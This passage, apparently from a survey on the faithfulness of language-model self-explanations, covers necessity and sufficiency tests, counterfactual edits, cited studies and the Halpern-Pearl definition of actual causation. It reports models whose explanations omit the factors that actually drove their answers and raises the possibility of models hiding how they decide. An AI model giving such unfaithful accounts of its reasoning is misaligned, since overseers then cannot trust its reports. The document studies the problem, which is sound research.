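Most insertions changed nothing, which complicates the scores because the Phi-CCT depends on the share of insertions that are influential. Suppose a model's explanations mention 80% of the influential words and 20% of the others. If half the insertions are influential, the Phi-CCT is 0.6. If only 1% are, it falls to about 0.15, even though the mention rates are the same. This is because most of the words mentioned are then uninfluential.

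To remove this effect, Siegel and colleagues proposed another measure, F-AUROC. They ask the model for explanations of various lengths and compare how often it mentions influential inserted words with how often it mentions uninfluential ones. The result ranges from 0.5, for uninformative mentions, to 1, and does not depend on how many of the inserted words are influential. Larger models did better on this measure too. However, the tasks involved common sense, where a faithful explanation is usually also one that people would approve of. The trend might not hold for models with an incentive to hide how they decide.

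Explanations rarely discuss single adverbs, so Matton and colleagues test concepts, such as an applicant's age or a patient's symptoms. They use GPT-4o to list the concepts in a question and to rewrite the question with one of them changed or removed. The model under study then answers each version 50 times. They measure a concept's causal effect as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the distributions of answers before and after the edit. This divergence is zero if the distributions are identical and grows the more they differ. They also record how often the model's explanations imply that the concept mattered. The faithfulness score is the correlation between this frequency and the causal effect across the concepts in a question.

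Fifty answers give only a rough estimate, so the researchers fit a Bayesian hierarchical model, which estimates the effects for all questions together. They assume that concepts in the same category, such as identity or behavior, tend to have effects of similar size, though the direction can differ. If gender strongly affects the answers to many hiring questions, the estimate for another hiring question shifts toward a strong effect. This pooling reduces noise but can make an unusual question look more typical than it is.

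On 30 questions designed to reveal social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 medical exam questions, they scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, respectively. These scores are too uncertain to rank the models with confidence. For example, the 90% credible interval for GPT-3.5 on the social bias questions is 0.42 to 1.00.

One medical question described a young woman with anorexia who arrived at a hospital after collapsing. Of all the concepts in the question, her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer, at 0.32, but no explanation mentioned it. Nearly all the explanations mentioned her vital signs and her refusal of further treatment, whose effects were 0.10 or less.

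Explanations can also score well while omitting an important factor. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on the bake sale question because its explanations always cited the men's tasks, which had the largest effect. They hardly ever mentioned the men's wealth, whose effect was almost as large.

### When the model proposes the edit

A counterfactual self-explanation should name a small change that would alter the model's answer. "Had this been a mansion, I would have predicted a higher price" may be true of almost any house, and it reveals little about the point at which the model's prediction changes.

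In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) measured both properties in seven models. They used three prediction tasks with so few features that they could ask each model about every possible case. One task was to predict whether a house cost more than $1.5 million from its area and number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, which gave 1,600 combinations. From the answers, they could identify every edit that would change a prediction and the smallest such edit.

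When the researchers asked only for a counterfactual, the edits nearly always worked but were much too large. OpenAI's o3 made edits that changed its prediction every time, but to turn a cheaper house into one worth more than $1.5 million, it set every feature to its highest possible value in 46% of cases. Across all models and tasks, only 2.9% of the edits were the smallest that would have worked.

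When the researchers asked for the smallest successful edit, the models usually changed too little. On an income-prediction task, the average success rate fell from 97% to 36%. The share of edits that were exactly right rose to 14.9% across the three tasks, and no model exceeded 32% on any task.

Unstable predictions don't explain most of these failures. The researchers reworded the income task in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91.4% of the unsuccessful edits failed under every wording. Mayne writes in the blog post that the models did not try to predict their own behavior when reasoning about the edits, and that asking them to do so barely helped. One possible reason is that training rewards models for predicting the world but not their own decisions.

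More capable models were not clearly better at this task. That seems to conflict with the finding of Kalyvas and colleagues that larger models more often succeed in changing their own predictions. But one of their two tasks was classifying film reviews, where a model can often succeed by replacing a few emotional words. Their models also started at one billion parameters, whereas the smallest open model in the other study had 27 billion. They also measured how much of the original text survived, not how far the edit was from the smallest successful one. That smallest edit is very hard to find in free text. Model size correlated strongly with success (0.87) but much less with closeness to the original (0.32).

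Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025) also found in *Mind the Gap* that models' proposed edits often fail to change the prediction. They have the model generate several varied candidates, then run each one and keep one that changes the prediction. They provide a formula for the number of attempts needed, and on average the method was 16 times faster than SHAP, a popular way of computing Shapley values. The method gives users a counterfactual that is true of the model. However, the evidence comes from running the edit, so a successful result does not show that the model could predict its own behavior.

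### Training models to mention what mattered

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* uses a necessity test as a training signal. In one example, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model says that Jordan wants to be helpful. With the word "secretly" inserted, the model says that Jordan wants to take the credit. A faithful explanation of the second answer should therefore mention the secrecy.

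The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses. An explanation earned a reward of 1 if it mentioned an influential insertion or omitted an uninfluential one, and 0 otherwise. Half the training examples contained influential insertions, so a model could not do well by always or never mentioning the insertion.

Phi-CCT scores were near zero before training. After training, they rose to 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen on random words, and to 0.66 and 0.61 on hints such as a teacher's opinion. The improvement carried over to other datasets, but hardly at all to other kinds of insertion. Llama reached only 0.18 on hints after training on random words, and no other combination of model and training showed similar transfer.

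The researchers also trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. These models learned to detect influential words, and their predictions correlated with the truth at about 0.54 and 0.55, but they still failed to mention those words in their explanations. Detecting an influence and disclosing it seem to be separate skills, at least in models of this size.

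Some of the improvement may have come from models changing their answers to match old labels, because the researchers determined which insertions were influential before training and did not update these labels as the models changed. The trained models also wrote shorter explanations, especially when they mentioned no influence, which lowers the risk of a wrong mention but gives readers less context.

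### Edits that change too much or too little

A necessity test can't be more reliable than the edit it uses. Matton and colleagues found that GPT-4o's rewrites were generally good but sometimes went wrong. In one, GPT-4o deleted an ultrasound finding of a mass near a patient's ovary but left in the question of what "this adnexal mass" had developed from. If the answer changes after such an edit, the cause might be the missing finding or a question that no longer makes sense.

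Edits can also leave part of the factor behind. In an edit meant to remove a patient's gender, GPT-4o deleted the word "man" but kept "he" and "his". If the answer stays the same after such an edit, gender may look unnecessary only because the pronouns still indicate it.

Some factors cannot vary separately. For a patient with a heart attack, GPT-4o listed "reason for the medical visit" and "symptoms" as separate concepts, although both consisted of the same chest pain, sweating and nausea. No edit can remove one and keep the other, so the question of which one the diagnosis depended on has no answer.

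Researchers can reduce these problems by rewriting whole passages realistically and discarding unnatural results. Siegel and colleagues had a language model rate how natural each sentence sounded after an insertion. They kept only the top 5%, because many sentences in the top 20% were still highly unnatural. Matton and colleagues asked GPT-4o to check whether each rewritten question was still coherent. Researchers could also edit the same factor in several different ways. If every edit changes the answer, the change is less likely to be due to an accident of wording.

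### Overdetermination

When several factors are each enough for the answer, removing them one at a time makes every one look irrelevant. This problem is called overdetermination, and better editing does not solve it. Under the "threat or insult" rule, if a text contains both, the answer stays the same when we remove only the threat or only the insult.

Hint experiments have the same limitation. If a model already chooses the hinted option without the hint, the hint cannot change its answer, so Young's procedure does not count the hint as influential. The hint might still have been enough to produce that answer if the model had initially chosen another option.

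Training on necessity can teach a model to make this mistake in its explanations. Suppose a flagged message already contains an insult and someone adds a threat. The message stays flagged, so the reward in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* would favor an explanation that leaves out the threat, even though the threat alone would have been enough to get the message flagged.

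The obvious reply is to change several factors together, as Matton and colleagues suggest for correlated concepts. Goethals and colleagues search for combinations of words or sentences whose replacement changes the output. Deleting both the threat and the insult removes the flag, which shows that the two together mattered.

Testing every combination requires many model answers. The medical questions in *Walk the Talk?* contained about ten concepts each. Removing them one at a time takes ten edits, but ten concepts have 1,023 combinations, and collecting 50 answers for each would take more than 51,000 answers for a single question. Goethals and colleagues suggest trying neighboring pieces of text together first, which would save time but could miss factors that are far apart.

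A combination of deletions that removes the flag may also include factors that had no effect. Deleting the threat, the insult and the greeting removes the flag, but so does deleting only the threat and the insult. We therefore need a combination in which every deletion is necessary. If the flag remains after each single deletion and disappears only when we delete both the threat and the insult, then either one was enough to keep it, provided the rest of the message stayed the same.

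## Sufficiency: do the cited factors secure the answer?

The cited factors are sufficient if they secure the answer even when other parts of the input change. To test this, a tester has to insert the factors, or keep them in place, and vary the rest of the input. Removing the factors can't test whether they are sufficient.

Pearl's probability of sufficiency (PS) covers cases in which the factor was absent:

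PS = *P*(*Y*ₓ = *y* | *X* = *x*′, *Y* = *y*′)

The symbols mean the same as in the definition of PN. Among cases that had neither the factor nor the answer, PS is the share in which adding the factor would have produced the answer. Under the "threat or insult" rule, the PS of the threat is 1, because the model flags any message that has a threat added to it. Under the "threat and insult" rule, adding a threat produces a flag only if the message already contains an insult, so the PS of the threat is the share of threat-free messages that contain an insult.

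The explanation "flagged because of the threat" is about a message that has both a threat and a flag, but PS covers only messages that have neither. PS is therefore evidence about the model's rule, and only indirectly about this flag. To learn whether the threat secured this flag, we would keep the threat and test how much of the rest of the message can change before the flag disappears.

A set of factors is sufficient if it fixes the answer whatever values the remaining factors take, within a stated range of inputs. Logicians call a sufficient set with no unnecessary members a prime implicant. For a message containing both a threat and an insult, the "threat or insult" rule gives two prime implicants, the threat alone and the insult alone. The "threat and insult" rule gives only one, which contains both factors.

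*Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) uses the term "minimal sufficient reason" for the smallest set of input features that keeps a prediction unchanged when held constant. Finding such a set is computationally hard, so most methods that work on large models return a worse set.

### Three strengths of sufficiency

"Whatever values the remaining factors take" is ambiguous when some factors influence others. Beckers uses the same loan example to distinguish three readings. In that example, income plus five times savings must exceed 225,000, and savings equal an initial deposit plus 30% of income.

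Suppose an applicant has an income of 50,000 and made a deposit of 25,000. Savings are then 40,000, the total is 250,000 and the bank approves the loan. The income and deposit are "weakly" sufficient, meaning the outcome follows if we set those two values and let every other variable follow its own equation. But an applicant who hears that income and deposit are enough might spend 20,000 of the savings. The total then falls to 150,000 and the bank refuses the loan.

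"Direct" sufficiency rules this out because it requires the outcome to follow no matter how all the other variables are set. Savings of 45,001 meet this condition because five times that amount is 225,005, which exceeds the threshold even with no income.

"Strong" sufficiency lies between the two. The explanation includes a set of protected variables, which nobody may interfere with, and the cited factors must determine the value of every variable in it. The outcome must then follow no matter how the other variables are changed. An income of 50,000 and a deposit of 25,000 are strongly sufficient if savings are in the protected set. Beckers favors such explanations because they include the condition they depend on. The applicant would learn that the income and deposit are enough as long as nobody interferes with the savings.

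Direct sufficiency implies strong sufficiency, which implies weak sufficiency. Beckers also proves that all three are equivalent if the causal model contains only inputs and an output, and no input influences another. Someone who edits prompts meets these conditions and doesn't have to choose between the three, but an applicant who acts on the explanation does. The choice also matters if we add the model's written reasoning or its activations to the causal model as variables.

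### Searching for sufficient sets

Requiring factors to guarantee the answer without exception is often too strict, so Watson and colleagues' algorithm, LENS (Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency), searches for factors that are sufficient with at least a chosen probability.

LENS draws a sample of inputs and tests the user's candidate factors in order of preference, usually from shortest to longest. For each factor, it calculates how often the model gives the answer in question when the factor is present. If this share reaches a threshold, LENS keeps the factor and skips any less preferred version of it. For example, once it accepts "contains a threat", it doesn't test "contains a threat and an insult". Finally, it calculates what share of the inputs with that answer the accepted factors cover. A low share means the model often reaches the same answer in other ways.

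If the probabilities are exact, LENS finds all and only the factors that meet the threshold and have no preferred alternative. With a finite sample, it tests statistically whether each factor meets the threshold, and Watson and colleagues prove that no method with the same false positive rate finds more of these factors. A higher threshold yields more reliable factors, but they cover fewer cases.

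Watson and colleagues also prove that Shapley values are built from a measure of sufficiency. Their calculation uses a "value function", which gives the model's average output when some features keep their actual values and the others vary at random. If the output is either 0 or 1, this average is the probability of a 1, so it measures how close the fixed features come to being sufficient for a 1. A feature's Shapley value is the average amount by which adding it to a set of fixed features raises the set's sufficiency.

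A high Shapley value does not indicate that a feature is sufficient. Suppose a message contains a threat and an insult, each of which appears independently in half of all messages. Under the "threat and insult" rule, the probability of a flag is 0.25 if we fix nothing, 0.5 if we fix one of them, and 1 if we fix both. The threat adds 0.25 when we fix it first and 0.5 when we fix it second, so its Shapley value is 0.375. Under the "threat or insult" rule, the probability is 0.75 if we fix nothing and 1 if we fix either. The threat's Shapley value is then only 0.125, although the threat is sufficient by itself.

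Citing more factors does not always make an explanation more sufficient. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) proves that the probability of keeping the same output never falls, on average over all inputs, as the set of fixed features grows. For a single input, it can fall. For example, a model might flag every message that contains an insult, and every message that contains a threat unless it also says "just kidding". Suppose 30% of messages contain an insult and, independently, 10% say "just kidding". Someone sends a message with all three features. If we fix only the threat, the probability of a flag is 93%. If we also fix "just kidding", it drops to 30%, because the message is then flagged only if it contains an insult.

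### Different quantities with the same names

"Probability of sufficiency" (PS) does not mean the same thing in every paper. Watson and colleagues define PS as the probability of the answer given that the factor is present, and the probability of necessity (PN) as the probability that the factor is present given the answer. They compare their PS to precision and their PN to recall. For a classifier that predicts a flag whenever there is a threat, precision is the share of predicted flags that are real, and recall is the share of real flags that it predicts. Beckers describes Watson and colleagues as using Pearl's PS, but that is a different quantity, which their framework can represent as a special case.

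*Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) uses the names PN and PS for the results of two kinds of edit to a single input. Its PN is how often changing one factor changes the output. Its PS is how often the output stays the same after an edit that keeps that factor and removes the other changeable information.

Twenty invented messages are enough to show how far the definitions diverge.

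| Message contains | Number of messages | Rule: "threat or insult" | Rule: "threat and insult" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat and insult | 3 | Flag | Flag |
| Threat only | 7 | Flag | No flag |
| Insult only | 6 | Flag | No flag |
| Neither | 4 | No flag | No flag |

The next table gives the PN and PS of the threat. Pawar and colleagues' versions apply to one input at a time, so the last column is for a message with both a threat and an insult.

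| Quantity and rule | Pearl | Watson and colleagues | Pawar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| PN, "threat or insult" | 0.7 | 0.625 | 0 |
| PN, "threat and insult" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PS, "threat or insult" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PS, "threat and insult" | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |

The last row has three different values for the same factor and rule. Pearl's PS is 0.6 because six of the ten messages without a threat contain an insult, so adding a threat would get them flagged. Watson and colleagues' PS is 0.3 because the model flags three of the ten messages that contain a threat. Pawar and colleagues' PS is 0 because their test deletes the insult, and the threat alone doesn't produce a flag.

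The PN values also differ under the "threat or insult" rule. Ten of the 16 flagged messages contain a threat, so Watson and colleagues' value is 0.625. The six insult-only messages lower this value, although they are irrelevant to what would happen to a threatening message if its threat were removed. Pearl's value of 0.7 is an average over the ten messages with a threat, and Pawar and colleagues' method would give the same average if applied to all ten.

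The word "sufficiency" has other meanings in this literature. One common metric, which *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) attributes to DeYoung and colleagues, keeps only the words the explanation selects and measures how far the model's score for its original answer drops. If the score falls from 0.90 to 0.85, "sufficiency" is 0.05, and lower numbers are better.

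*The Sufficiency-Conciseness Trade-off in LLM Self-Explanation from an Information Bottleneck Perspective* (2026) defines an explanation as sufficient if it lets other language models reach the correct answer. This tests how informative the explanation is. A model could pass by giving a good textbook argument unrelated to how it reached its own answer.

*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) uses "strongly sufficient" in a second sense, for models that add up the outputs of several components, each of which takes only some of the features as input. The prediction must stay the same even if two components that share an uncited feature receive different values for it. No real input can give one feature two values, so this condition is stricter than ordinary sufficiency, but it is easier to check because one can find the worst case for each component separately. This definition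 does not include Beckers's condition about protected variables.

### Why sufficiency depends on the range of inputs

All of these measures depend on which inputs the tester considers. An empty explanation is sufficient if the tester considers only the original message, because nothing can change, while hardly any explanation is sufficient across every possible text. "The threat was enough" may hold for private messages between users but fail once the tester includes news reports that quote threats.

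This problem is severe in language because a few extra words can reverse a sentence's meaning. Suppose a model rates "the acting was good" as positive and "nobody would say the acting was good" as negative. All the words of the first review also appear in the second, so no selection of them guarantees a positive rating. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) derives upper bounds on sufficiency and concludes that high values are unlikely, even under relaxed definitions, if a dataset has many pairs like this. The limits apply to ordinary inputs, so strange edits can't be the only cause of low sufficiency.

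An explanation can reveal an answer without giving a sufficient reason for it. The same paper describes an explainer that highlights a comma only when a review is positive and a full stop only when it is negative. Anyone who knows this rule can tell the answer from the highlight. But negative reviews contain commas too, so a comma is not sufficient for a positive answer.

### Alternative inputs from the model itself

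The range is harder to choose for free-text explanations. If an explanation consists of words selected from the input, a tester can keep those words and vary the others. An explanation such as "the patient's heart seems healthy" contains no part of the input to hold fixed, and it is unclear which other patients it covers.

In *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026) extend the definition of sufficiency to explanations of any form. They ask whether an explanation contains enough information to account for the model's output across the inputs that could have the same explanation. They also prove that if the output varies across inputs that share an explanation, the explanation can be sufficient under one distribution of inputs and insufficient under another.

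The heart disease example shows how this can happen. The explanation cited only normal cholesterol and blood pressure, but the prediction changed with the patient's age. If we test the explanation on patients in their forties with normal cholesterol and blood pressure, it may well look sufficient. If we test the same explanation and model on a range that includes older patients, it doesn't.

Since no distribution is the obvious one for free text, Nguyen and colleagues let the model provide it. Their method has four steps:

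1. The model answers the original input and explains its answer.
2. The researchers give the explanation back to the model and ask it to write alternative inputs that fit.
3. The model answers each alternative input.
4. The researchers compare the distribution of these answers with the distribution for the original input.

SCSuff is an information-theoretic measure of this property, "self-consistent sufficiency". Unlike a hint experiment, it does not require the tester to guess in advance which factor the explanation might have left out. Where a targeted edit like those in hint experiments was possible, SCSuff gave results consistent with it.

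The explanations were generally insufficient. Nguyen and colleagues call the test setting favorable to the models, presumably because each model wrote the inputs for its own test. SCSuff was only weakly correlated with the model's size, accuracy and output uncertainty. *Sufficiency is Relative*, an earlier version of the paper, described it as uncorrelated with all three. Siegel and colleagues, however, found that larger models were better at mentioning the words that had changed their answers. The two studies may not conflict, since mentioning an influential word requires much less than listing enough information to secure the answer.

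The researchers could also use the model's activations at the final token to predict which explanations would score highest and lowest. Someone with access to these activations might therefore be able to spot insufficient explanations without running the whole procedure.

A good SCSuff score can be misleading. If the model explains its heart disease prediction without mentioning age and then generates only patients in their forties, its answers will agree and the test won't detect the omission. An explanation that states or hints at the answer could also lead the model to write inputs with that answer, much as the comma gave away a positive review. A bad score is more informative because it means the model's explanation also fits inputs to which the model gives other answers.

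### Testing both criteria on the same explanations

Pawar and colleagues at the bank BNY tested necessity and sufficiency side by side. They count eight models, but four of these are GPT-5.4 with reasoning off or at low, medium or high effort. The other four are Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

In one task, the model read a client profile with 18 fields, such as age, income and financial goals, and recommended one of 13 financial advisors. In the other, it rated the risk of a prompt from 1 to 5. Each prompt combined an ordinary request with three or four risky passages, such as an attempt to get around a model's safety rules (a jailbreak) or a request for illegal advice. Each task had 100 synthetic inputs. With each answer, the model ranked the three factors that had influenced it most.

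The models had to choose these factors from a fixed list. When they could use their own words, about 93% of the positions in the advisor rankings changed if the researchers asked again, compared with 24% when they used the fixed list. Much of that difference came from paraphrase, so the fixed list made the explanations easier to test. Using the list also means the results do not apply directly to ordinary free-text explanations.

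To measure necessity, the researchers replaced one client field with the most different valid value, or deleted one risky passage. To measure sufficiency, they kept one field and marked the other 17 as unknown, or kept one risky passage and deleted the others. They left the list of advisors and the ordinary request in place in every test. They ran each edited input three times at temperature zero and counted any change in the advisor or risk score, even by one point, as a change of output.

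They then calculated the Spearman correlation between the model's ranking and the measured scores. The correlation is 1 if the two orders match exactly and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| Model | Advisor choice, necessity | Advisor choice, sufficiency | Prompt risk, necessity | Prompt risk, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.181 | 0.169 | 0.479 | 0.603 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.571 | 0.273 | 0.573 | 0.698 |
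| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.153 | 0.265 | 0.014 | 0.354 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 0.194 | 0.288 | 0.414 | 0.524 |
| GPT-5.4, low | 0.428 | 0.515 | 0.429 | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.4, medium | 0.452 | 0.450 | 0.475 | 0.637 |
| GPT-5.4, high | 0.353 | 0.498 | 0.356 | 0.480 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.462 | 0.373 | 0.711 | 0.755 |
| Average | 0.349 | 0.354 | 0.431 | 0.580 |

Random rankings would have an average correlation of zero, so the models' rankings contain some information, but they are far from accurate. With three factors and no ties, swapping two neighbors in an otherwise perfect ranking gives a correlation of 0.5, and three of the four averages are below 0.5. GPT-5.4 accounts for half the rows. Counting it only once lowers the average for advisor choice and sufficiency to about 0.30 but barely changes the other averages.

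Some of the disagreement is unavoidable because the instructions asked the models for a single ranking that considered both whether changing a factor would change the outcome and whether the factor alone would determine it. These two criteria often order the same factors differently. Among the three cited factors, the correlation between measured necessity and sufficiency scores ranged across models from 0.18 to 0.35 for advisor choice and from 0.38 to 0.87 for prompt risk. A single ranking cannot perfectly match two different orders. Sonnet 5's rankings of client fields, for instance, matched necessity about twice as well as sufficiency.

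### Stronger factors that the models left out

A ranking can put the cited factors in the right order and still omit an important one, so Pawar and colleagues checked whether any uncited factor scored higher than the weakest of the three cited ones. For advisor choice, at least one did in 57.6% of cases for necessity and 58.1% for sufficiency. For prompt risk, the figures were 25.8% and 8.9%.

The tasks are not directly comparable, because a client profile has 15 uncited fields and a risky prompt usually has at most one uncited passage. If there were no ties, a model that chose three of the 18 fields at random would find the top three once in 816 attempts. The models did well by comparison, but someone who relied on their explanations would still miss a stronger factor more often than not.

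Some omitted factors also had a large influence. In advisor choice, changing the strongest uncited field altered the recommendation 69.8% of the time on average, almost as often as changing the field the model ranked first (73.1%). Keeping only the strongest uncited field preserved the recommendation 49.2% of the time, more often than keeping only the field in any of the three cited positions. The figures for the uncited fields are probably slightly too high, because the best of 15 scores, each from three trials, is likely to be high partly by chance.

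The three cited fields averaged 0.584 for necessity and 0.264 for sufficiency, nearly the same as the three strongest uncited fields, which averaged 0.561 and 0.261. The models had cited three influential fields but left out three others that were about as influential.

In the prompt-risk task, the models cited jailbreak attempts, when present, more often than any other factor. Yet harmful requests and requests for illegal advice had more effect on the risk score under both criteria. The models may have named the category that sounds most serious. A reviewer who counted citations would misjudge which factors most affect the scores.

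GPT-5.4 selected factors better with more reasoning. The share of advisor explanations that omitted a more sufficient field fell from 76% without reasoning to 60%, 48% and 40% at low, medium and high effort. For prompt risk, it fell from 25% to 12%, 9% and 3%. The order of the cited factors did not improve as steadily, as the table shows. Opus 4.6 omitted a more sufficient client field less often than Sonnet 5 (52% against 76%), but Sonnet's rankings agreed better with the measured scores.

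### Limits of the sufficiency scores

The edits were clean because every field and passage in the synthetic inputs was a separate piece of text. But these inputs may combine features in ways that real clients and users rarely do. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, wrote the requests and risky passages. Pawar and colleagues can't release the exact records, partly because the records come from the bank's own evaluation formats, so other researchers can't repeat the study on the same data.

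The masked fields are a more serious concern. For their main necessity test, the researchers avoided marking even one client field as unknown, because missing information might affect the recommendation, but the sufficiency test marks 17 of the 18 fields as unknown. A low score might therefore mean that the remaining field mattered little, or that the model reacts oddly to a nearly empty profile. A high score is also ambiguous if the model recommends a default advisor when it has no client information. Masking all 18 fields would show how often the recommendation stays the same without any client information.

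Hase, Xie and Bansal raised the general problem for the older practice of keeping only the most important words. Inputs with most of their features removed are unlike anything the model normally encounters, so its behavior on them may be a poor guide to its behavior on whole texts. *ICE* (2026) tested seven language models and found that the choice of edit could shift faithfulness results by up to 44 percentage points. It evaluated methods that score word importance, not self-explanations, but testing self-explanations requires the same kinds of edit. *ICE* also compared each explanation with random selections of the same size, which is useful because an explanation that preserves the answer no better than random words provides little information.

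Herrewijnen and colleagues add that researchers rarely measure a model's sensitivity to wording separately. Pawar and colleagues did vary the strength of their necessity edits. In the two models they checked, replacing the top-ranked risky passage with one from a different category changed the risk score 70.6% of the time, compared with only 31.1% for a replacement from the same category. Some of the same-category changes may be reactions to wording, since the type of risk stayed the same.

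Each score also covers only one factor. The right advisor for a client may depend on the combination of the client's goals and assets, in which case keeping either field fixed alone would not preserve the recommendation. Under the "threat and insult" rule, for example, each factor scores 0 in Pawar and colleagues' test, and so their average is also 0, although the two together guarantee the flag. To test whether three cited fields together secured a recommendation, one would have to keep all three fixed and vary the other 15.

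## Actual causation: which factor produced this answer?

Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later if Suzy had not thrown. Her throw was therefore not necessary for the bottle to shatter, so the but-for test wrongly implies that it was not a cause. Testing for sufficiency does not single out her throw either, because each throw was enough to shatter the bottle.

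An explanation like "the threat is what decided it" makes the same kind of claim about a flag that we want to make about Suzy's throw. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published the best-known definition of an actual cause in 2001 and updated it in 2005. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) simplified it, and this modified version is the easiest to apply.

### Running the definition on Suzy and Billy

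A causal model with one variable for each throw and one for the bottle treats Suzy and Billy alike, since the bottle shatters if either of them throws. Halpern and Pearl therefore add a variable for whether each rock hits:

*SH* = *ST*  *BH* = *BT* × (1 − *SH*)  *BS* = max(*SH*, *BH*)

*ST* is 1 if Suzy throws, and *SH* is 1 if her rock hits the intact bottle. *BT* and *BH* are the same variables for Billy, and *BS* is 1 if the bottle shatters. The second equation means that Billy's rock hits only if he throws and Suzy's rock does not hit.

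Under the modified definition, an event is an actual cause of an outcome in a given context if it meets three conditions:

- AC1: The event and the outcome both occurred.
- AC2: There is a set of other variables such that, if we change the event and hold those variables at their actual values, the outcome no longer occurs.
- AC3: No smaller part of the event meets AC1 and AC2.

The variables held fixed in AC2 are called the witness. The witness can be empty, in which case AC2 is the but-for test, so any single fact that is a but-for cause is also an actual cause. AC3 matters when the proposed cause combines several facts. Without it, if dropping a cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

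The table shows what the equations give under the interventions we need.

| Intervention | *ST* | *BT* | *SH* | *BH* | *BS* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (what happened) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suzy does not throw | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Suzy does not throw, *BH* held at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Billy does not throw | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Billy does not throw, *BH* held at 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

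Suzy threw and the bottle shattered, so her throw meets AC1. If we only stop her from throwing, Billy's rock hits and the bottle still shatters. But Billy's rock did not actually hit, so we may use *BH* = 0 as the witness. With *BH* held at 0, the bottle stays intact when Suzy does not throw, so AC2 holds. Her throw is a single event with no smaller part, so AC3 holds.

Billy's throw also meets AC1, but no witness makes it meet AC2. Suzy's rock actually hit, and it still hits when Billy does not throw, so the bottle shatters whichever variables we hold fixed. If neither had thrown, the bottle would have stayed intact, but the two throws together fail AC3 because Suzy's throw already meets AC1 and AC2 on its own. Billy's throw is therefore neither a cause nor part of one.

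The witness blocks the backup route, so AC2 tests whether Suzy's throw mattered along the route that actually operated. The resulting hypothetical is odd because Billy throws accurately at an intact bottle and does not hit it. Halpern defends it by pointing out that people argue for Suzy as the cause by saying that her rock hit the bottle and Billy's did not.

The moderation model that stops checking once it finds a threat has the same equations. The threat corresponds to Suzy's throw and the insult to Billy's, so the threat is an actual cause of the flag and the insult is not. To show this, we have to remove the threat while holding the insult check at "nothing found". We can't do that by editing the message alone, because the result of the check is a value inside the model.

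### How the three versions differ

The original and updated definitions allow the witness variables to take values they did not actually have. To show that Suzy's throw was a cause, we can suppose that Billy did not throw, so that whether the bottle breaks depends on her. But we could equally suppose that Suzy did not throw and conclude that Billy's throw was a cause.

Halpern and Pearl blocked this with a sufficiency condition. The candidate cause must still bring about the outcome when the witness variables have their imagined values and any of the remaining variables go back to their actual values. Billy's throw fails this condition because the bottle stays intact, even though he throws, if we imagine that Suzy did not throw and put *BH* back to its actual value of 0.

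The 2005 update responded to a counterexample from Pearl and Mark Hopkins. In their example, a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots a gun. In fact, A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C kills the prisoner. Under the original definition, A's loading the gun is a cause of the death, because we may imagine that B shot and C did not. The updated definition requires the sufficiency condition to hold even if we adopt only some of the imagined changes. If we imagine only that C did not shoot, the prisoner survives, so A's action is no longer a cause.

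The modified definition allows only actual values in the witness and doesn't need the sufficiency condition. It is also stricter. Halpern proves that any single event that is a cause, or part of a cause, under the modified definition is a cause under both older definitions.

The older definitions have some strange consequences that the modified one avoids. Suppose candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2. Only A's voters are causes of the victory. If we add a third candidate who receives no votes, the older definitions count B's two voters as causes too, because if eight of A's voters had switched to the new candidate, a switch by one of B's voters would have produced a tie with A. Under the modified definition, B's voters are not causes.

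### Overdetermination and joint causes

Lightning strikes a dry forest just as an arsonist drops a lit match, and the forest burns down. If the fire needed both, each is a but-for cause, and all three definitions count each as an actual cause.

If either the lightning or the match was enough to start the fire, the definitions disagree. Under the original and updated versions, each is a cause, because we can suppose the other was absent. Under the modified version, neither is a cause alone, because the other was actually present and would still have started the fire. Together they are a cause, and each is part of it. Halpern notes that what we ordinarily call a cause often corresponds to part of a cause under the modified definition.

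The verdicts change with the size of each contribution. In one example, company A dumps 100 kilograms of a pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die.

| Amount needed to kill the fish | Original and updated definitions | Modified definition |
|---|---|---|
| 120 kg | A and B are each a cause | A and B are each a cause |
| 80 kg | A is a cause, and B may be | Only A is a cause |
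| 50 kg | A and B are each a cause | A and B are one joint cause |

In the middle row, the older definitions count B as a cause only if A could have dumped between 21 and 79 kilograms. If A's only options were 0 and 100, B is not a cause. Whether B counts as a cause therefore depends on something A could have done but didn't. The same problem arises for any classifier that adds up evidence and compares the total with a threshold.

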